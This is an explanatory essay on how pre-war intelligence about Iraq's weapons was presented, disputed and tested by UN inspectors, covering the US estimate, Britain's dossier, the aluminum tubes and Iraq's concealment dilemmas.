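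The intelligence officer in charge of the paper told the committee that he had his staff avoid "we" as a matter of style, because he did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. But the agencies' 1998 white paper on Iraq used "we" only once and still hedged, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Other officials said that naming the agencies that dissented on the tubes might have shown Iraq that rockets were a believable cover story. That worry made little sense, since Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it built rockets from the same alloy.

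The agencies had already left some hedges out of the key judgements of the secret estimate, which they wrote in three weeks instead of the usual several months. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the key judgement "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" should have carried a caveat from the body of the estimate. A State Department analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the key judgements. Doubts could therefore be lost when the agencies wrote the key judgements, or later, when officials wrote the white paper or a speech.

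### Who read the estimate

Every member of Congress was allowed to read the 92-page estimate, as were aides with security clearances. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey reported in The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the whole estimate before the vote, 38 offices said the senator had not or could not recall, and 36 senators gave no answer. The Intelligence Committee's spokeswoman said that no record exists of who read it. By 2007 senators had good reason to say they had read it, so 22 may be too high.

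Senators who read the intelligence estimate voted both ways. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, opposed the war and cited the dissents by the State and Energy departments, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy also read the estimate and said its findings were enough to make him vote no. Joseph Biden said he had read it and voted yes, and Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Saddam had the weapons. Russ Feingold was unconvinced after attending briefings and looking at a draft.

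The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23. After the committee's report came out, a senator quoted by PBS (2004) said that Congress would not have done so "if we knew what we know now". By then, however, senators also knew that no weapons had been found, which they could not have learned from any document in 2002. If all of them had read the dissents, the vote would probably have been closer, but it is not clear that the outcome would have changed.

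The committee's members were the senators best placed to compare the two versions before the vote, and most of its Democrats recalled reading the secret one. The committee did not examine how well it had done its own oversight in those months, as the Heritage Foundation objected. The public could not compare the versions until July 2003, when the White House released extracts from the estimate. The CIA released a fuller version in June 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

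### Britain's dossier and the 45-minute claim

Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. It carried the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who agree on Britain's intelligence assessments. The JIC had never produced a public document before.

The JIC had told ministers how little it knew. In March it called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In August it admitted knowing little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998, and on 9 September it warned that intelligence "remains limited". Readers of the dossier learned only that secret intelligence "cannot tell us about everything", while Blair told Parliament that the picture it gave was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Lord Butler, who led an official review in 2004, concluded that the dossier had gone to the outer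 limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. He later accused Blair of being "disingenuous", according to Index on Censorship.

The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could use some of its chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original report was vague. It gave an average of 20 minutes, and a maximum of 45, for moving munitions into place for an attack. JIC staff judged that it meant battlefield munitions going from forward stores to nearby units, which would have been unremarkable. They left this judgement out of the dossier, and some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles. The Iraq Inquiry recorded that defence intelligence specialists had wanted to introduce the claim with "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge". The Center for Public Integrity noted that Bush repeated the claim in a radio address four days after the dossier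 was published, and attributed it to the British government. British intelligence later doubted one of the people who had passed the report on.

The dossier also mentioned the aluminum tubes. Butler found, in a passage quoted by Salon (2004), that the JIC had left out that the tubes would need "substantial re-engineering" before they could work in centrifuges. The omission strengthened the impression that the tubes were for a nuclear program.

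Secrecy also kept evidence from the government's own specialists. In September British intelligence received a report from a new source that Iraq was speeding up its production of chemical and biological agent. The report reassured the officials drafting the dossier, but the service withheld it from the experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff who could have judged its credibility, because it thought the source too sensitive. Brian Jones, their chief specialist on these weapons, tried to register his doubts about the stronger claims and mostly failed, as the Federation of American Scientists recounted from his book *Failing Intelligence*. The service withdrew the report in July 2003, after the invasion.

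Butler accepted that the government had not meant the dossier to argue for a particular course of action, but the later Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, concluded that the government designed it to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text.

In his foreword to the dossier, Blair said he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. It had not, and Chilcot thought the JIC should have told him so. According to the Iraq Inquiry, an official had written during the drafting that the foreword could be "as loaded as we like in terms of the political message", as long as it was consistent with the dossier. The Inquiry observed that few readers would have distinguished the prime minister's opinion from the JIC's. Readers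 could also easily miss the dossier's more reassuring statement that Iraq could not make a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

### Experts who saw only the conclusions

Most people with access to the American evidence already believed that Iraq had weapons, and many who could have tested that belief received only conclusions or selected facts. Albright cites press reports that in 2002 a senior Pentagon official, an expert on nuclear weapons, rejected the explanation that the tubes were for rockets because he had heard that they fitted no known Iraqi rocket. The IAEA had already reminded Washington that Iraq once declared 160,000 tubes of this kind for rockets.

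Allies also got a partial picture. CIA officials went to Australia in late 2001 to argue that the tubes were for centrifuges, and Australian officials found them persuasive. Australian government scientists became sceptical once they examined samples. In July 2001 the CIA's centrifuge analyst had presented his case to IAEA experts in Vienna. The experts, some of whom had spent years building centrifuges with aluminum rotors, explained why they thought he was wrong. Two senior IAEA officials later told Albright they had learned that the analyst told Washington the IAEA supported him.

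The American public first heard of the tubes on 8 September 2002, from a front-page New York Times story that quoted unnamed officials. That day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". Albright's institute then disclosed that well-qualified government analysts disagreed. Officials had to admit the disagreement, but tried to discredit the analysis by the Department of Energy, the State Department's bureau and the IAEA. Several government analysts said they were under pressure not to speak publicly. When Albright asked the CIA's press office for more information, a spokesman refused to discuss the subject.

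Officials also leaked to reporters a new argument that Iraq's later orders had tighter tolerances than the tubes seized in Jordan. Outsiders could not judge this without the specifications. According to Albright, nearly all the centrifuge experts in the United States and abroad who evaluated the case rejected the CIA's view.

Colin Powell knew about the disagreement over the aluminum tubes when he told the Security Council in February 2003 that "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" thought they were for rockets. This was accurate, but as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* points out, it grouped the American government's specialists with the Iraqis. His listeners could not tell that the "other experts" included the people in Washington who knew most about centrifuges.

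### Did politicians bend the intelligence?

People still disagree about whether the agencies simply got Iraq wrong or inflated the threat under White House pressure, a dispute that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes. In 2004, the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, or that Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA had pressured them. A DIA analyst told the committee that people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, but when asked, he could not give an example of an assessment on Iraq that had changed as a result.

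The Robb–Silberman commission, which also found no political pressure on analysts, had no authority to study how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) attacked it for delivering "half a report". The paper emphasized the cases of two CIA analysts who lost their posts after questioning the claims about Curveball and chemical weapons. But both raised their doubts after the invasion, so their treatment is better evidence that managers resisted admitting a mistake than that politics had caused the mistake.

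Carnegie also asked why the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious estimates before 2002. The change was partly due to new evidence, since the agencies had in the meantime misread the tubes and believed Curveball. But the politics had also changed. On 26 August 2002, before the agencies had begun their estimate, Cheney declared that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Any analyst who then expressed serious doubt was contradicting the vice president. Tenet later wrote that Cheney's statement went well beyond what his analysts could support.

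Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, described this kind of influence in a 2006 article. He argued that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. In his account, analysts could sense which conclusions their superiors wanted, and policymakers steered the agencies' work by repeatedly asking about subjects that helped their case.

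The case against the politicians is strongest on al-Qaeda, where their claims went well beyond what the agencies believed. In July 2002 the DIA found no compelling evidence of direct cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda. A separate Pentagon team told White House officials that the two had a "mature, symbiotic relationship", and on 25 September Bush said that they "work in concert". In 2008 the Senate committee compared officials' public statements with the intelligence and found that it did not support their claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda. Their statements about weapons had generally matched what the agencies believed, though they often left out the disagreements and uncertainties.

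Sir Richard Dearlove, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, returned from Washington in July 2002 and reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". He later told the Iraq Inquiry that he had meant the attempts to connect Iraq with terrorism, though critics have often quoted the remark as proof that the White House shaped the intelligence on weapons.

Defenders of the administration are largely right that allied services also believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and Hans Blix later admitted that he had privately suspected Iraq too. Their argument is weaker on the tubes and on terrorism. The IAEA had examined the tubes and judged them unlikely to be for centrifuges, and Blair's foreign policy adviser thought the American view of the links between Iraq, terrorism and WMD was "not proven at best".

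On this evidence, officials probably did not order analysts to change their conclusions about weapons, but they did choose which conclusions the public heard. Secrecy made that easier, because people who had read the doubts were not free to quote them.

### The case for secrecy

Governments had good reasons to hide some of what they knew. Saddam's police would have been merciless to any informant they identified. Albright thinks American and Australian intelligence could probably monitor the tube supplier's calls and messages easily. If Washington had explained how it learned of the order, Iraqi buyers might have been more careful with the next one. Officials also told the Senate committee that publishing their views on when Saddam would use his weapons would be "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". Even admitting ignorance can help a target, because it shows that the target's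 concealment is working.

These reasons do not apply to much of what was left out. Keeping the words "we judge" would not have exposed a source. Iraq had specified the tubes itself, and it could guess that Washington knew about them after Jordan seized the shipment. Publishing their dimensions in September 2002 would have revealed little to Baghdad, and it would have let outside engineers compare them with the rocket.

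### Why open debate did not correct the error

Kaufmann (2004) argued in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that public debate failed to expose exaggerated threats before the Iraq War, even though the information needed to refute nearly all of the administration's claims was available before the invasion. Scholars of democracy have often expected public debate to expose such exaggeration before it leads to war.

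Kaufmann gave five causes for the failure. Officials changed the question from how to contain Iraq within its region to how to stop an attack on Americans. They controlled which intelligence became public. A president has more authority on foreign policy than his critics, however good their evidence. The press, independent experts and the opposition did not provide the check that the theory predicts. Finally, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left a sense of crisis. He thought the first four causes were built into the American political system, so the failure could happen again.

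One secret that became public gives his argument some support. On 9 October, two days before the Senate vote, the Washington Post reported the estimate's judgement that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked. This contradicted the claim that nobody could deter him, but the war resolution still passed easily.

Kaufmann went too far in denying that mistakes by the intelligence agencies had caused the errors, as the Senate committee's report showed that same summer. He also overestimated how much outsiders could have refuted. They could have shown that the tubes fitted a rocket, or that the al-Qaeda link was weak. But nobody outside Iraq could have proved that it had no chemical or biological weapons. Critics could at most have shown that the evidence for them was thin.

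Others dispute his account of the causes. Freedman's *War in Iraq* (*Survival*, 2004) placed the episode in a long tradition of overstating threats to prepare the public for sacrifice, which makes the shock of 2001 look less decisive. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both presidential power and public fear as explanations and emphasises the silencing of a majority opposition in early 2002. If that is right, a more honest white paper in October 2002 would have come after many potential critics had stopped arguing.

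The published claims also affected how governments interpreted later evidence. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry report, describes the dossier as part of the baseline Britain used to judge Iraq's later statements and the success of the inspections. When Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had no weapons of mass destruction, officials who trusted the dossier had reason to think Iraq was lying.

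## What did the inspectors find, and why did Iraq still look guilty?

UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for ten days when Iraq made its December declaration. They stayed for sixteen weeks, until the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites in that time, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. The IAEA made 237 inspections at 148 sites.

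The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had restarted a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, and no hidden stockpile. They did find missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, and scattered remains of the programs Iraq had run before the Gulf War.

Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. His *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) reported that inspectors always arrived without notice and almost always got in promptly, even at presidential sites and private houses. He had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where the inspectors were going. By then the teams had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results from the three-quarters they had screened agreed with what Iraq had declared.

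### Testing the nuclear claims

Inspectors have a better chance of finding a nuclear program than a store of germs or nerve gas, because enriching uranium for a bomb takes large plants and specialised machines and can leave traces nearby. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, described the search to the Security Council on 7 March in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. By then his inspectors had made 218 inspections at 141 sites. They collected air samples every week and tested water, sediment and plants. In three weeks they drove radiation detectors over some 2,000 km and surveyed more than 75 facilities. They saw no sign of nuclear work in the buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998.

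The IAEA brought in an international team of centrifuge manufacturing experts to examine the aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for a rocket. It handed over design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples from the rocket project, and the inspectors compared these with what Iraqi staff told them in interviews. The inspectors learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The first copies worked badly and the project stalled for long periods. Several committees tried to revive it, and each one changed the specifications.

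This mundane explanation fully accounted for the fine tolerances that had made American analysts suspicious. If Iraq had forged the records, the forgeries would have had to match the interviews, the samples and the IAEA's knowledge of Iraqi industry since 1991. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

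The inspectors also asked whether Iraq could have built centrifuges some other way. Iraq still had plenty of strong aluminum from the 1980s, but its machines for shaping tubes were poor. It had bought strong magnets of twelve designs, and the inspectors traced earlier purchases to missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the magnets Iraq declared could go straight into a centrifuge, but it probably knew how to make ones that could, so the IAEA planned to keep monitoring its magnet industry.

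The IAEA took less than six weeks to determine that the Niger papers were not authentic. UN News' *IAEA chief* reported that on 27 January ElBaradei told the Council he did not yet have enough information about the alleged uranium purchases. The IAEA then obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared its form, contents and signatures with those of the alleged sale documents. It also questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger. Iraq said it thought an official's trip to several African countries in February 1999 might have started the story. Outside experts agreed with the IAEA's finding.

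ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that, after three months of intrusive inspections, inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons ...". He added that some uncertainty was unavoidable and that monitoring would continue. In January he had asked for a few more months to give credible assurance, calling them "a valuable investment in peace". He had most of his answer within six weeks, and the United States invaded less than two weeks after his March report.

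### Where the tips led

Intelligence agencies sent UNMOVIC to many sites where they suspected weapons work. "In only three cases did we find anything", Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that June, and none of the finds was a weapon of mass destruction. The IAEA Bulletin (2004) lists them as a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty warheads made for chemical agent. The documents, found in a private home, were mainly about enriching uranium with lasers.

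Blix had complained that he was getting too little intelligence. From about January he had enough sites to visit, but he was finding nothing interesting at them. Agencies with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons should have been able to point to some of the weapons, even though agencies hold back information to protect their sources and Iraq might have emptied some sites before the inspectors came. The failed tips were therefore evidence about the agencies' sources as well as about Iraq.

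Inspectors also found conventional munitions at several of the sites that held no banned weapons. This helped explain the satellite images, because it showed that Iraq was moving ordinary arms around the country. Colin Powell had shown the Council two satellite pictures of a munitions depot, with trucks that American analysts thought were there for chemical decontamination. Blix noted that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and said the movements "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

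Inspection worked where Iraq did have something illegal. Iraq had declared its al-Samoud 2 missiles and insisted that they were within the permitted range. Experts from several countries studied the Iraqi data and unanimously concluded that they were not. Iraq gave in, and crews destroyed about 70 of the missiles under UN supervision before the inspectors left.

UNMOVIC also confirmed part of Iraq's account of what it had destroyed in 1991. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agent, and in early 2003 it began digging up the disposal site. The remains, together with those that inspectors had found there in the 1990s, accounted for 128 of the bombs. Liquid from two of them tested positive for anthrax. The excavation could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

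### What Blix did and did not say

Blix gave no verdict on chemical and biological weapons comparable to ElBaradei's on nuclear ones. He reported that he had found no such weapons beyond a few empty munitions, but that Iraq had not accounted for much of what it once had. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs on Iran in the 1980s than it had claimed, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. Blix told the Council that it must not conclude that the agent existed but could not rule it out. He came closest to saying that something remained when he considered anthrax, but after reviewing the evidence with his scientists, he decided that it was not compelling.

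He agreed with Washington that Iraq had the burden of proof. Iraq had to hand over any remaining weapons or show that they were gone, and the inspectors did not have to find that proof for it. He disagreed about what followed if Iraq failed. In his view, the Council could then have no confidence that Iraq had disarmed, and so had no grounds for lifting sanctions, but it also had no right to treat missing paperwork as proof of a stockpile.

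Blix criticised Iraq for cooperating better on process than on substance. Since November it had cooperated well on matters such as opening doors, but its declaration of 7 December contained almost nothing new to answer the outstanding questions. Blix said so publicly on 27 January, and recalled that the statement "shook them". Over the following weeks, Iraq set up commissions to look for forgotten weapons and documents, and supplied the names of 83 people who had helped to destroy chemical weapons in 1991.

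Blix welcomed these efforts when he presented UNMOVIC's quarterly report on 7 March, but he said that steps taken three or four months after the Council's resolution were not the "immediate" cooperation it required. The efforts had not yet settled the main questions. Interviews were also going slowly. Over the winter, UNMOVIC asked 54 Iraqis to talk in private, and 14 did. It had to leave before it could question the people said to have destroyed the anthrax.

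Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take months, rather than weeks or years, even with Iraqi help, and that long-term monitoring should follow. In June he reported that the list of unresolved questions was no shorter than when he began. He thought that much might have stayed unaccounted for even if Iraq had kept cooperating.

### How much an empty search proves

Opponents of the war attacked Blix for not saying that Iraq had no weapons, and its supporters attacked him for not finding any. Both sides wanted proof that a search that found nothing could not provide. Finding nothing should make people less confident that weapons exist, by an amount that depends on how likely the inspectors were to find any that did.

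Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and that a search would find them 60% of the time if they were there. Imagine searching 100 countries that look just like Iraq, 90 of them armed. The searches would find weapons in 54 of the armed countries and miss them in the other 36. They would also find nothing in the 10 unarmed countries. Of the 46 countries where the searches found nothing, 36 would be armed, so an official whose search of Iraq finds nothing should now be 78% sure that it has weapons.

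If a second search with the same chance of success also found nothing, the figure would fall to 59%, and a third would lower it to 37%. Someone who was nearly certain at the start should by then think the claim is probably false.

This works only if the searches are independent, so that weapons missed by the first have the same 60% chance of turning up in the second. If all three teams look in the same places with the same instruments, they will miss the same things. In the extreme case, the second and third searches add no information and the official's estimate should stay at 78%.

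Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of armed countries keep their weapons on trucks or underground, where the teams do not look, and each team has an 80% chance of finding weapons kept anywhere else. A single search would still find an armed country's weapons 60% of the time. But three empty searches would now lower the official's belief that the country is armed only to 70%, and a thousand more would leave it at 69%. One search of the trucks and tunnels, with a 60% chance of finding weapons kept there, would lower it from 70% to 49%.

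Blix knew about these blind spots. Intelligence agencies told him that Iraq was moving its weapons by road and doing banned work underground. His inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, and had used ground-penetrating radar at several places, but had found nothing forbidden. They were still working out how to stop trucks at random and fly in by helicopter to take samples. He told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

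The 731 inspections should therefore not be treated as independent tests. The empty searches were strong evidence against a nuclear program, fairly strong evidence against hundreds of tons of chemical agent, and much weaker evidence against a small hidden stock. Blix thought it hardly plausible that Iraq could keep a whole chemical stockpile on the move, and an Iraqi official told him that the risk of road accidents alone would have ruled out driving biological agents around. Even if Iraq had a few hours' warning, inspectors would still catch a missile program or a large store of chemical weapons, but they could easily miss a few vials.

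### The case against waiting

Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said on 9 March that the IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear program in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Two days earlier, Powell had told the Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from declaring that Iraq had no nuclear program, according to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting.

Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, accepted responsibility for its failure to find Iraq's undeclared sites before the Gulf War. At that time the IAEA checked only what governments declared, under rules its member states had written, and he noted that the CIA hadn't known about the sites either. After the war the IAEA gained much wider powers in Iraq. A crash effort to build a bomb in 1990 and 1991 came to light in 1995, but it had failed long before then. Blix had no idea what Rice was referring to when she cited 1998.

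The failure on biological weapons is harder to dismiss, because UNSCOM had four years of access before it exposed the program in 1995. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, also observed that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons that inspectors destroyed in the 1990s. Inspectors had seldom found a hidden weapon. That could mean that little was hidden or that they were bad at finding it, and in March 2003 nobody could be sure which. An official who took the second view might give each search only a 30% chance of finding hidden weapons if they existed. Three independent searches that found nothing would then lower the official's belief that Iraq had hidden weapons from 90% to 76%, instead of to 37%.

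Powell also argued that inspectors would not have to chase a government that had decided to disarm. He counted nearly 30 cases in UNMOVIC's own working paper in which Iraq had failed to support its claims with credible evidence, and 17 in which inspectors had found evidence against them. He said Iraq had taken its recent steps grudgingly and mainly under the threat of force. He was right about the threat. Blix thought outside pressure might well explain why inspectors had such easy access, and even Russia's foreign minister, who opposed the war, gave the military build-up some of the credit.

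But the threat was hard to keep up. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes the problem in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Early in 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that its troops could not stay in forward positions, ready to fight, through the summer heat. Iraq might stop cooperating if the United States sent them home, but keeping them there gave the United States a reason to attack by spring.

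Blix believed Washington should have stopped the build-up at 50,000 troops, when he thought Iraq had become much more helpful. With 250,000 soldiers in the desert, he said, the momentum was unstoppable. Nobody knows whether the smaller force would have been enough. But the Council had options between invading in March and inspecting indefinitely. Germany wanted a deadline for each unresolved question, and France accepted a faster timetable but refused an ultimatum while the inspectors were reporting cooperation.

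Powell's argument also left out that inspections might deter Saddam from rearming. There is no evidence that Saddam ordered anyone to resume making chemical or biological weapons before the war, and the Washington Institute, an American think tank, suggested that he may have feared inspectors would catch him. Blix was not opposed to using inspections to contain Iraq for years, although he admitted that the Security Council might tire of it.

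### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq had reasons to keep inspectors away from some places even if it had no weapons in them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists and officials. In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said that Iraqi officials feared from the start that foreign intelligence services would use the inspections to eavesdrop on them.

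Their fear was justified. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had for three years slipped agents and listening equipment into UNSCOM's operation and used the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. By then, removing Saddam was also official US policy, so information about his guards and movements could have helped someone kill him.

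Espionage made Iraqi obstruction harder to interpret. A government hiding nerve gas would block inspectors from entering a palace or security office, but so would a government afraid of air strikes or a coup. Blix remembered Iraqis quarrelling during UNSCOM's inspections over whether five inspectors or ten could enter a house that turned out to be empty. He attributed some of this to pride. A refusal of access was therefore weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed to people who assumed Iraq had nothing else to protect.

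The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNSCOM's inspectors had remained employees of their own governments, while UNMOVIC's worked for the UN. Blix insisted on "one-way traffic" with intelligence agencies, which could tell inspectors where to look but would get nothing in return. Iraqis still sometimes accused his staff of spying. He understood why, since inspectors inevitably saw conventional weapons that a foreign air force would want to find.

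### Destroying the weapons in secret

Iraq's leaders made their worst mistake in 1991, when they secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that they had not declared to the inspectors. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq's senior weapons scientists had advised a full declaration because they thought it impossible to hide programs with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil overruled them and decided that Iraq should admit only what foreigners already knew. He gave the intelligence services a few weeks to invent other purposes for the rest.

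The cover-up failed almost at once. That summer inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment, and Iraq had to admit to a nuclear program it had just denied. Iraq also had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that the inspectors had not found. Iraqi officials later said, independently of one another, that they had feared an attack if they admitted to these as well. So Iraq burned or blew up the weapons and poured the chemicals into the ground.

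The inspectors then spent years trying to account for every bomb and every litre. Nobody could measure how much had soaked into the soil, and Iraq had destroyed or hidden many of the records. Even in 2003 Blix found it mystifying that Iraq could list the people who had transported the weapons but not the quantities they had carried. He allowed that this could be innocent, because documents are easier to destroy than people's memories. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogators that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether failing to disclose everything had also been a mistake, he said only that it was a very good question.

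### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the position Iraq was now in the "cheater's dilemma." A government that has cheated has to decide how much to reveal. Each new admission makes it look less trustworthy, which makes sanctions relief less likely, but it will not get relief by continuing to deny everything either.

The 1995 argument over biological weapons shows how this worked. By that spring, UNSCOM had strong evidence of a program. Tariq Aziz, who often spoke for Iraq abroad, wanted to admit it and get the sanctions lifted. Kamil objected that Iraq had hidden its biological work inside its earlier declarations on chemical weapons, so a confession would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had made large amounts of biological agent but implausibly denied ever putting any into weapons.

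Kamil defected to Jordan the next month. Officials in Baghdad did not know what he would tell the inspectors, so they collected boxes of documents they had been hiding and locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm. They then hinted that the inspectors should look there. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had been "a genuine attempt to come clean", and that major concealment had ended the year Kamil defected. At the time, foreign governments took the boxes as proof that Iraq was always hiding something more.

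The CIA had formed that view by October 1991, when its analysts judged that Iraq was resisting inspection mainly to keep its future options open, rather than because it feared revealing what it had done. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a sensible reading of that summer's events, but says no one seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed. Iraqi leaders did have much to fear from their past. They had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and in private they talked about the Nuremberg trials.

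Saddam also had less control over his officials than outsiders supposed. When he ordered full cooperation, ministers spent hours pleading with staff who would not believe the order was genuine. Some feared that a new disclosure would anger him even if he had authorised it. Others had hidden centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Several senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said that Iraq had no weapons, so foreign intelligence services could have recruited well-placed Iraqis who sincerely told them that it did.

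In early 2002 the Iraqi government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer the American accusations. Officials objected that publication would break non-proliferation rules, expose former suppliers and give away details of Iraq's missiles. In the thousands of pages of correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer consulted, no one objected that it might expose an active program. This is good evidence that there was none, since the officials were writing to each other and had little reason to pretend.

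Iraqi officials' caution made Iraq look worse once the inspectors returned. They removed some historical information from the December declaration, even though Iraq had already given it to the UN, because they feared that someone would read it as a new violation. Iraq had no nerve gas, but officials told guards and site staff never to mention it, to avoid trouble. In February Powell read the Security Council an intercepted order to stop using the words "nerve agents" in radio instructions, and presented it as evidence that Iraq was hiding such weapons.

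### Did Saddam want to look armed?

Many people attribute Saddam's behaviour to his fear of Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. The ISG concluded that he wanted the Iranians to think he might still have chemical or biological weapons. Blix compared this to hanging up a "Beware of the dog" sign without having a dog. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* quotes a 2009 press report saying that Saddam, after his capture, told the FBI he had bluffed because of Iran.

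Pauly found no new evidence for this explanation in the Iraqi records. He argues that Iraq hid its past mainly from the governments that were punishing it, because it expected them to punish it more if they learned the truth. Braut-Hegghammer adds that UN inspectors had already suggested the Iranian motive in 1992, and that some of the same people took part in the investigation after the war, so they may have found what they expected to find.

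The bluff theory also fits poorly with what Iraq did. Iraq repeatedly told the UN that it had no weapons, and by 2003 it was destroying missiles in front of inspectors. In a recorded meeting in late 1998, Saddam assured his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Fear of Iran may have made him less eager to prove his weakness, but fear of punishment better explains the false declarations and missing records.

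### Compliance without a reward

By 1998 Iraq had another reason not to help the inspectors, because the United States had made clear that disarming would not be enough to get sanctions lifted. The Security Council had said in 1991 that it could lift them once Iraq disarmed, but it had not promised to do so automatically, and the United States could veto the decision. In August 1998 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

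In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. That October Congress made it US policy to overthrow him.

Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. A threat can change a government's behaviour only if that government believes complying will stop the punishment. American officials worried that their threats were not frightening enough, and hardly considered whether Saddam believed that anything he did would spare him. Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames disorder inside the Iraqi state too much, but their accounts fit together well. Iraqi deception and confusion explain much of the suspicion that had built up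 by 1995, and American policy explains why Iraq had so little to gain from dispelling it afterwards.

He admits that his theory does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors return in November 2002. By then Iraq had even less reason to expect a reward. President Bush had said publicly in April 2002 that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway". When Blix and ElBaradei urged Iraqi officials in February 2003 to be more open, one of them replied, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen". Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, nodded in agreement, but he kept proposing ways to settle the old questions until shortly before the invasion. He told reporters that Iraq was no longer trying to escape a war but did not want to provide the case for one.

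## What do other disputed weapons claims show?

Between 1998 and 2007 the United States faced three smaller disputes about secret weapons work, in Sudan, North Korea and Syria. It bombed the site in Sudan, negotiated a visit to the one in North Korea, and declined to attack the one in Syria, which Israel then destroyed. In the much larger case of Iran, the United States and Israel attacked in June 2025 and again from February 2026, the second time over a nuclear danger that the American agencies' published assessment did not support.

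### The factory in Sudan

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. Al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania thirteen days earlier, killing more than 200 people. President Bill Clinton's administration said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to nerve agent production.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA source had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical with few known uses other than making the nerve agent VX. The administration also pointed to bin Laden's financial ties to Sudan's military industry. But the administration did not know who owned the factory, and officials said at first that they knew of no medicines it sold, when in fact it made a large share of Sudan's medicines.

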